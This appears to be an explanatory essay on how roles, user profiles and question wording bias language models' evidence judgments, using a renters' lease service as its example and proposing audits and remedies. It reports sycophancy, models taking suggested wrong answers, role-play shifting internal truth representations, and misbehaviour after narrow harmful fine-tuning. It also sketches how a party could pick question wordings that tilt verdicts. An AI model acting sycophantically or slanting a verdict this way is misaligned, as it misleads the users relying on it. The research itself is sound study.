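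He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how naming an interpretive method in the prompt affects a model's judgments. Five open-weight models judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for Claude, such as a rule to minimise unsupported assumptions about the user. The models judged each reply first with no guidance and then under each of 12 interpretive strategies modelled on those that judges use. These included reading a rule narrowly, by its text, and reading it broadly, by its purpose.

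To find each model's default, He and colleagues took the cases in which the narrow and broad strategies led it to opposite verdicts, and checked which of the two its unguided verdict matched. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, so in these cases the narrow strategy reversed the usual verdict more often than the broad one did. The default also varied by rule. Most models read a rule against toxic, racist or sexist replies narrowly, but they almost always read a rule about existential risk broadly. A model whose prompt names no strategy therefore still uses one, and the developer may not know which.

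The models often disagreed when the prompt left the method open. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models dissented in more than half of the conversations. He and colleagues then tested the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was highest, or close to it, when the prompt named no strategy. Some rules benefited from many strategies and others from only a few. Because these rules started with the most disagreement, the benefit may be smaller for the other 51.

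Allowing fewer strategies can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues argue that in principle it can't. If ten of twelve strategies lead to "complies" and two to "violates", a restriction that leaves one of each turns a clear majority into an even split. Agreement under a shared method also doesn't prove that the method suits the rule.

Someone can still take a side by choosing the method of interpretation. A landlord in a dispute about windows would benefit from asking for a narrow reading, even if the model then applied it consistently. To be fair to both parties, whoever chooses the method has to choose it before knowing whom it will help.

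The wording of a question is a less visible way to get a favourable reading. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026), apparently a later version of *Not ready for the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 scenarios based on insurance contracts. In one, a satellite navigation system breaks in a minor accident, and the model has to decide whether ordinary speakers would call it a car "accessory". Each scenario came with nine versions of the question. One asks whether the driver is covered, another whether he is not covered, and a third whether the model disagrees that he is covered.

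These small changes could reverse a model's conclusion, and Purushothama and colleagues warn that people with a stake in the outcome could exploit this. The models' answers agreed only moderately, at best, with those of 1,338 people. Fourteen of the models were open-weight and the other was GPT-4, which is several generations old, so the size of the problem in current models is uncertain. But someone could exploit it without assigning the model a role. For example, a letting agency could try nine neutral-looking questions, use the one that most often favours landlords, and truthfully say that it never told the model to take a side.

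### When the model does not take up the role

A model may also fail to argue for a side when a prompt asks it to. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) examined a system that combines scores from a critical, a balanced and a charitable evaluator of the same political statement. The design depends on the three evaluators staying different. Dietrich tested it on 30 English and 30 German statements, including the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run. The charitable evaluator received a fact-check of each statement and assessed the statement five times. Mistral Large then classified the reasoning as charitable, balanced or critical. Role fidelity is the share of assessments whose reasoning matches the assigned role.

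With the system's original prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a fidelity of only 10% as the charitable evaluator. That prompt also included an instruction that the fact-check always took precedence, so Claude may have followed it at the expense of the charitable role. Dietrich revised the prompt to instruct the evaluator to look for a valid core or an understandable intention even when the fact-check contradicted the statement. With the revised prompt, fidelity on the English statements was 39% for Claude and 67% for Mistral Large, and on the German statements it was 48% and 68%. The table shows how the English assessments were divided, with Claude's counts calculated from Dietrich's summary measures.

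| Model in the charitable role | Charitable | Balanced | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 35 | 57 |
| Mistral Large | 96 | 33 | 15 |

When Mistral Large left the role, it usually gave a balanced assessment. Claude more often argued for the opposite side. In the combined system, a defender that switched sides would leave two critics and no defender, which Dietrich considers worse than only losing the defender.

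Dietrich explains this as the facts overriding the role. In each assessment, the evaluator also rated the statement's factual argument from −2 to +2. Claude was charitable in all 40 assessments where it gave the argument +1, in 18 of the 35 where it gave 0, and in none of the more than 70 where it gave −1. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed roughly the reverse pattern as the critical evaluator. It stayed critical in all 22 assessments where it gave −2 and in 78% of those where it gave −1, but in none of the 56 where it gave 0 or above.

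The explanation is plausible, but these figures support it less than they appear to, because the rating and the reasoning come from the same evaluator. A model that dismisses a statement for any reason will probably rate it poorly and write about it critically, so the two would match even if the facts did not affect its judgment. An independent rating of each statement would avoid this problem.

The subjects of the statements give another reason to doubt that clear facts were the main cause of Claude's low fidelity. Its fidelity was lowest, at 18%, on ten ideologically charged English statements, where values matter most. It was 48% and 50% on the two groups about policy outcomes and contested evidence. Nearly all ten statements are positions associated with the American right, such as support for broad tariffs and an end to diversity programmes in federal agencies. A political leaning in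 the model could have overridden the role instead.

The comparison between the two models has another weakness, because Mistral Large classified all the texts, including its own. It also merged the fact-checks that both models received. Some of its 28-point lead may come from classifying its own style as charitable. Human graders could settle this by classifying a sample of the texts without knowing which model wrote each one.

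Human experts, like models, may depart from their side when the evidence is clear enough. In *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, McAuliff and Arter asked 100 experts to review a police interview with a child. Despite the paper's title, the experts' planned testimony favoured the side that hired them when the interviewer had asked few suggestive questions, but not when the interview was highly suggestive.

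These results complicate the measurement of drift. Suppose the model takes up a role in a share $a$ of its runs, that the role then moves the evidence score by $\Delta$, and that it has no effect in the other runs. The average effect is

$$\text{signed shift} = a\,\Delta$$

A signed shift of −0.05 could come from a model that always takes up the role but judges almost impartially ($a = 1$, $\Delta = -0.05$), or from one that takes up the role in a tenth of its runs and is then badly biased ($a = 0.1$, $\Delta = -0.5$). Opposite shifts can also cancel if the model sometimes switches sides, as Claude did.

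Researchers can distinguish these cases by also collecting an output that the role should affect. If the tenants' adviser writes a strong brief for the tenant and still gives the same probability of harm as the landlords' adviser, the model has taken up the role and judged impartially. If the brief is also balanced, the matching probabilities are little evidence of how the model would judge if it did take a side. The same ambiguity arises in the audit of company filings, where gemma-4-31B's evidence score hardly changed when it was given the role of a short seller. Its personalised scores, which were allowed to reflect the role, would help to show whether it had taken the role up.

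Whether low fidelity to the role is a fault depends on what the user asked for. A model that argues for the landlord is little help to a tenant who wants the best available argument on a weak point, but a tenant who wants to know the chance of winning is better served by a model that ignores the role. Dietrich's revised prompt asked for a charitable interpretation and an honest factual score in the same answer, which made both harder to do properly.

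### What the model says and what it represents as true

After writing a brief for the tenant, a model may rate the lease as more likely to be harmful. Its reading of the lease may have changed, or it may still be playing the role. Researchers have tried to find out which by using probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They used yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For each question $q_i$, the probe gives a score $\phi$ to the true answer $a_i^{+}$ and to the false answer $a_i^{-}$. The margin adds up the differences:

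$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

The margin is positive when the model's activity separates true from false answers in the usual direction, and negative when that direction reverses. Telling the model it was "opposite day" and showing it a few examples of reversed answers made the margin negative. The probe might therefore have been detecting the answer the model was expected to give instead of the true one. To reduce that risk, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day examples, so it had to identify true answers whichever answer the prompt called for.

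The new probe's margin still reversed during role-play. It was negative for questions about the topic by the end of two conversations, one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed much the same. In a scripted argument about whether the speakers were conscious, the model's representation swung back and forth as each side spoke. Replaying a conversation written by another model produced similar changes, but a science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt presented it as a story.

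*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found much less internal change from some kinds of role-play. The researchers had models play historical figures and compared two kinds of claim now known to be false, those the figure would have believed and those the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. If the model's representation of truth follows the character, the aether claim should move towards the true statements and the claim about the Sun should not.

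Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to answer in character changed its answers, but its internal representation of false claims the character would have believed, such as that the aether exists, barely moved towards that of true claims. The model represented these claims as slightly less false than those the character would have rejected, so the role had some internal effect. The model also backed down easily when challenged. After asserting as Darwin that the aether exists, it was told that many experts disagreed and replied that it was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

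More intensive character training moved the representation further, at least in the larger of the two models tested. The largest change came from fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as risky financial advice, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Those models maintained their false claims about half the time when challenged.

These findings support two readings of what happens when a model advises tenants. The role may change only what the model says and leave its estimate of the lease intact. The light fine-tuning results fit this reading, as does the weak effect of a story that the prompt labels as fiction. Alternatively, arguing for the tenant may change what the model represents as true about the lease. The reversals in conversation fit this second reading, and they are closer to the lease example because they came from text in the prompt rather than new training.

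Neither study settles the matter, partly because a probe may not measure belief. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and a claim about chakras does become more likely in a conversation that keeps mentioning them. The questions also differed, since Sturgeon and colleagues chose facts that models know well, whereas one of Lampinen and colleagues' conversations was about consciousness, where the right answer is disputed. Whether "reasonable wear" covers a threadbare carpet is a different kind of question again, because the model has no stored fact to rely on and has to form a view from the text.

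A follow-up such as "Now answer impartially" could recover the model's original estimate if the role changed only its words. But if arguing for the tenant changed the model's representation, the reply may still favour the tenant without any sign that it does. Asking in a new conversation, with the lease but not the brief, avoids having to know which happened.

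## Keeping the reading of the evidence apart from the advice

A renters' website can tailor its advice without telling the model to act as a tenants' adviser. It can keep the model neutral and describe the tenant in a user profile. It can also ask for the evidence verdict and the recommendation in separate fields, where the tenant's situation is meant to inform only the recommendation. Asaad and colleagues tested both remedies in their audit of company filings.

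### From role to profile

In the profile condition, the model always played the neutral analyst and read the same eight passages from each filing as before. The prompt gained one line, headed "User context", which described an investor in the third person. The short seller's counterpart was a user who is "tail-risk-focused" and "weighs covenants, leverage, and adverse disclosures heavily". If $\beta$ is the role's effect on the evidence score and $\gamma$ is the matching profile's effect, then

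$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{|\gamma|}{|\beta|}$$

On DeepSeek-V3.1, the short-seller role moved the evidence score by 0.195, and the profile moved it by 0.045, which is 77% less. Across the twelve models, the reduction for this pair ranged from 51% to 87%, with a median of 73%.

The remedy usually worked for the other pairs too. In 37 combinations of model and role, the role had moved the evidence score by at least 0.05. The profile moved it less than the role had in 32 of them, and the median reduction over all 37 was 61%. Three of the five exceptions involved the momentum trader, whose role had only a small effect, and the other two involved Llama-3.1-8B.

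Some of the reduction may come from the wording, because the profiles are milder than the roles. The short-seller role includes an order to "probe for" accounting concerns and hidden liabilities, while the profile is only a description of what the user cares about. Every profile prompt also contained the neutral analyst's instruction to reason only from the evidence, which the role prompts lacked. Asaad and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not separate the effect of the profile's wording from that of the neutral role. A cleaner test would include the evidence-only instruction in both prompts and reuse the role's wording in the profile, as in "The user is an activist short seller who probes for accounting concerns, hidden liabilities and downside risk".

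*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) suggests that the wording of a profile matters. It compared six ways of signalling the same ten personas to a model, and the conclusions about how models treat different groups varied with the signal. More explicit signals seemed to change the responses more. The personas were sociodemographic, so the result may not carry over to investors, but results from a single profile wording are weak evidence for a claim about profiles in general.

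### What the separate fields add

The role conditions already used both fields, so separate fields alone did not stop the drift.

Asaad and colleagues separated the effects of the two remedies with a two-by-two test, which combined either a role or a profile with an output format that did or did not have separate fields. Under both formats, the profile left between 16% and 39% of the role's effect, so the profile framing works even without the separate fields. Like the audit's other additional checks, this test covered only two models.

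The percentages don't show how much the separate fields reduce drift. Suppose the role moves a single score by 0.40 and a separate evidence score by 0.20, while the profile moves them by 0.10 and 0.05. The profile's effect is 25% of the role's in either format, but adding the second field halves the drift under both the role and the profile. A developer needs all four effects to judge whether the extra field is worth adding.

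### Where the profile helped less

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the only model tested on other kinds of text, and its reductions there were far smaller than the 77% to 91% seen on company filings.

| Documents | Median role effect | Median profile effect | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 0.024 | 0.014 | 32% |
| Medical syntheses | 0.114 | 0.101 | 11% |
| Court opinions | 0.012 | 0.013 | 6% |

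The role effect for court opinions was so small that the percentage reduction mostly reflects noise. Asaad and colleagues attribute the smaller reductions to the limited room for interpretation, but this again fits the medical syntheses poorly. The clinician's effect on those barely fell, from 0.100 as a role to 0.097 as a profile. The medical roles may have contained fewer orders like "probe for", leaving less for the milder wording to remove, but that is a guess. Until someone tests leases, a renters' charity shouldn't assume that its reduction will resemble the one for company filings.

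The remedy also worked less well for small companies. On DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect that remained with shared passages and a profile was two to four times as large for companies worth under $10 billion as for those worth over $50 billion. Smaller companies' reports may be less standardised, or they may have appeared less often in the training data, and comparing companies by size can't show which explanation is right. Either explanation would be a reason to include badly drafted and unusual leases in a test.

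### Leakage

The audit also measures how well a model keeps the user's preferences out of the evidence score. Leakage is the evidence shift as a share of both shifts:

$$L = \frac{|\text{evidence shift}|}{|\text{evidence shift}| + |\text{recommendation shift}|}$$

The recommendation shift is the profile's effect on the personalised score. Leakage is 0 if the profile affects only the recommendation and 0.5 if it affects both scores equally. Average leakage over four profiles ranged from 0.05 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.37 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Model size did not predict leakage.

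Because leakage is a ratio, it can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a tenant's profile moves one model's evidence score by 0.10 and its recommendation by 0.90, which gives a leakage of 0.10. Another model's scores move by 0.02 and 0.03, which gives a leakage of 0.40. The first model looks four times better, although its evidence score moved five times as far. A developer could also lower leakage by making the recommendations more extreme, without improving the evidence verdict. Reports of leakage should therefore include the absolute evidence shift.

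A low leakage value also doesn't show whether a role changes a model's reading of the evidence, because the audit calculates leakage only for profiles. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest leakage of the twelve models, but the short-seller role still lowered its evidence score by 0.43 on identical passages.

### What the profile costs in adaptation

A profile that barely affects the evidence verdict may also barely affect the advice. In the Coca-Cola filing, the long-only investor and the short seller had personalised scores of +0.30 and −0.70 on the same passages. When the matching profiles replaced the roles, the evidence scores were between +0.10 and +0.20, as intended. But both users received a personalised score of −0.30 and the same advice to hold, despite their opposite priorities. The model apparently gave the tax dispute as much weight for a growth investor as for one who fears large losses,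 which may be sensible.

One filing can't show how common this is. The momentum trader's profile is a broader warning because it usually changed neither score much, which Asaad and colleagues call over-suppression. The equivalent for the lease service would be giving a tenant who must move on Friday the same recommendation as everyone else. Checking only the evidence verdict would miss this failure.

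### Profiles and the model's independence

A profile can also change how readily a model disagrees with its user. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) compared nine models' replies with and without an invented user profile. Each profile described the user's age, work, personality and other traits in 100 to 150 words, and the prompt did not tell the model how to use it. Another model then judged each pair of replies, so a figure of 50% means the profile made no difference.

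When models answered 250 requests for personal advice with and without a profile of the user, the reply with the profile was more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8% of pairs. The profile seems to have made the models more willing to question the request. On 250 accounts of personal conflicts, it had no consistent effect on how much blame the models assigned to the writer. In debates, however, the reply with the profile was more open and less confident in 70.4% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl also gave one model a description of Washington, DC, of similar length and found no such effect, so a longer prompt does not explain the result.

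Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation strengthens a model's independence when it acts as an adviser and weakens it when it acts as a peer. The evidence for a difference between roles is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the questions and measures changed along with the role. The judging model was instructed to treat hedging as a sign of openness in the debates, and hedging also rose in the advice. The study also counts as peer interaction a set of conversations in which users pushed for an easy option that undermined their long-term goal, even though the model was prompted to help the client reach that goal. A direct test would put the same question to the same model in both roles and score the replies the same way.

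The results are more reassuring for questions with known answers. When users stated a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy, adding a profile did not systematically make the models more likely to adopt that answer. A profile may therefore have little effect on the answer to a question such as "Who pays for a new boiler?", but it may still affect an open-ended argument about whether the lease is fair.

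### Recording the verdict before the role

A stricter separation uses two prompts. The model first receives the lease and the evidence question, with no role or profile, and returns a 0.30 probability of harm. The software stores that figure. A new prompt then gives the model the figure and the tenant's profile and asks for a recommendation. The profile can't affect the stored figure because it wasn't in the first prompt.

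Asking for both answers in one conversation gives less protection. Kelley and Riedl had one model, Qwen3 235B, state a position and defend it against ten rounds of objections from a second copy of itself. The model became more likely to abandon its position as the rounds went on. A profile of the opponent did not significantly raise the rate of reversals, but objections built around the opponent's personal experiences did. Some reversals may have been reasonable, since the objections could contain real arguments and the prompt allowed the model to reconsider. Still, a verdict on the evidence that comes first in a conversation can change later, and only a stored copy is protected from such changes. The mock litigants who learned their side after reading the case settled more often, which also supports reading first, but nothing prevented their first reading from changing afterwards.

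Two prompts cost more than one, and separating them removes useful information, such as how long the tenant plans to stay, along with the bias. The developer can restore such facts by writing them into the evidence question, as in "How likely is a tenant who stays for one year to pay more than £1,000 for repairs?" Details that the model would notice only in a particular role are harder to restore. If it spots clause 14 only as the tenants' adviser, the stored figure will be too low for everyone. In the second prompt, the model may also distort the figure by describing a 30% risk as alarming, so the developer may prefer to calculate the recommendation from the tenant's costs and have the model explain it.

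### Showing several roles side by side

A website can also show two labelled verdicts side by side, one from the tenants' adviser and one from the landlords' adviser. This keeps each verdict fully adapted to its role and shows the reader how much the verdict depends on that role. It can also flag doubtful answers, as in the study of story comparisons.

The drawback is that the reader now has to settle the disagreement. A tenant who receives 0.55 and 0.20 may believe whichever figure they prefer, or take the average. The average is accurate only if the roles err by equal amounts in opposite directions, and in the audit they did not. On shared passages, the short seller lowered the evidence score by 0.26 on average and the long-only investor raised it by 0.05, so the average of the two would still be about 0.10 below the neutral score. The display can also fail if the model doesn't take up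 one of its roles, as with the charitable evaluator that often argued the critics' case. Showing each role's reasons and the clauses they rely on would help more than showing two numbers, because the reader could check those clauses.

### Training the model to ignore the cue

The remedies so far leave the model as it is. Consistency training changes the model so that it gives the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a user's remark that they like answer A. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training collects the model's own answer to the plain question and trains the model to give that answer when the cue is present. Activation consistency training works on the model's internal state $h$ at each token $t$ and layer $l$, and minimises the average of

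$$\left\| h_{t,l}(\text{with cue}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{without cue}) \right\|^2$$

where $h^0$ is the state before training. The average covers only the text that follows the cue and is identical in both prompts. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
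| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on plain questions stayed within about 2.5 points of its earlier level. The gains were smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted most suggestions. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. Their test couldn't show whether a model ignored too many suggestions, because every suggested answer was wrong.

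Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with these two methods and two others, on the same questions. They then tested the models on questions they had got wrong without help, adding a hint that named either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The drop for correct hints minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points, so correct hints lost slightly more influence, if anything.

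The effect of the training also depended on where the hint appeared. All the training hints came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the hint to the end of the prompt, activation training removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints, and training on answers made Llama follow them more than before. A method that rewards the model for giving the hinted answer no more often than usual was the least sensitive to position, but only on Llama. Training with hints at several positions helped when the hint came at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the benefit when the hint came at the front. Adjusting the training answers according to whether the hint was right mostly weakened the whole effect.

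The models tested were small and answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and a hint is a different kind of cue from a role. For a lease, the results suggest that a model trained to disregard "You are an adviser to tenants" at the start of the prompt might still respond to it after the document, and that the training could make the model ignore a tenant who is right about the boiler. Gupta and colleagues point to a promising alternative by Wang and colleagues (2026), which rewards correct answers on questions where half the hints are right. Models trained this way kept their performance when the hint was correct. The method requires questions with known answers, which a lease service would have to pay lawyers to supply.

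A role also differs from a hint because it is irrelevant only to the evidence verdict and should still shape the advice. Training the whole reply to stay the same across roles would remove the personal advice along with the drift, so a developer should train only the verdict this way. The target would still be the model's neutral reading, so if that reading misses clause 14, the model will learn to miss it when acting as the tenants' adviser too.

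*The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested whether training could reduce the influence of user profiles, using pairs of better and worse replies to questions about emotions. The better replies were correct, showed no influence from the profile and stated that the profile was irrelevant. After training on 500 examples, two small models were more accurate when a profile was present, and the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users narrowed. The models also became worse at following instructions, which would be a serious problem for a service that relies on an instruction to keep two fields apart.

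### A short audit

A charity could test its own lease service as follows:

1. Collect 100 leases like those the service receives, including some unusual ones.
2. Write an evidence question with a definite meaning, such as the probability that the tenant will pay more than £1,000 for repairs within three years. Ask separately how strongly this tenant should avoid the lease, from 0 to 1. The shared scale is necessary for calculating leakage.
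3. Write prompts for the neutral reader, the role, a profile with the same content as the role, and an irrelevant placebo role. Use three wordings of each.
4. Run every prompt three times on every lease, with identical text and a new conversation each time. This takes 3,600 runs.
5. Calculate the average shift from the neutral condition for each field, and compare it with the shifts from rerunning and rewording the neutral prompt.
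6. Read the ten leases whose evidence verdict moved furthest. Add the role's reason, without its conclusion, to the neutral prompt and see whether the neutral verdict moves as well.
7. Describe two tenants who should get different advice on the same lease, such as one with no savings and one who must move on Friday, and check that they do.

Suppose the audit produces these invented averages:

| Prompt | Evidence shift | Recommendation shift | Leakage |
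|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, reworded | 0.01 | 0.01 | not meaningful |
| Role | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Profile | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The charity should replace the role with the profile, which removes 73% of the evidence shift and keeps 80% of the recommendation shift. If the profile had moved the recommendation by only 0.03, leakage would have been 0.50 with the same evidence shift. The evidence verdict would be no worse, but the tenants would get almost no personal advice. The charity should then try a more specific profile before going back to the role.
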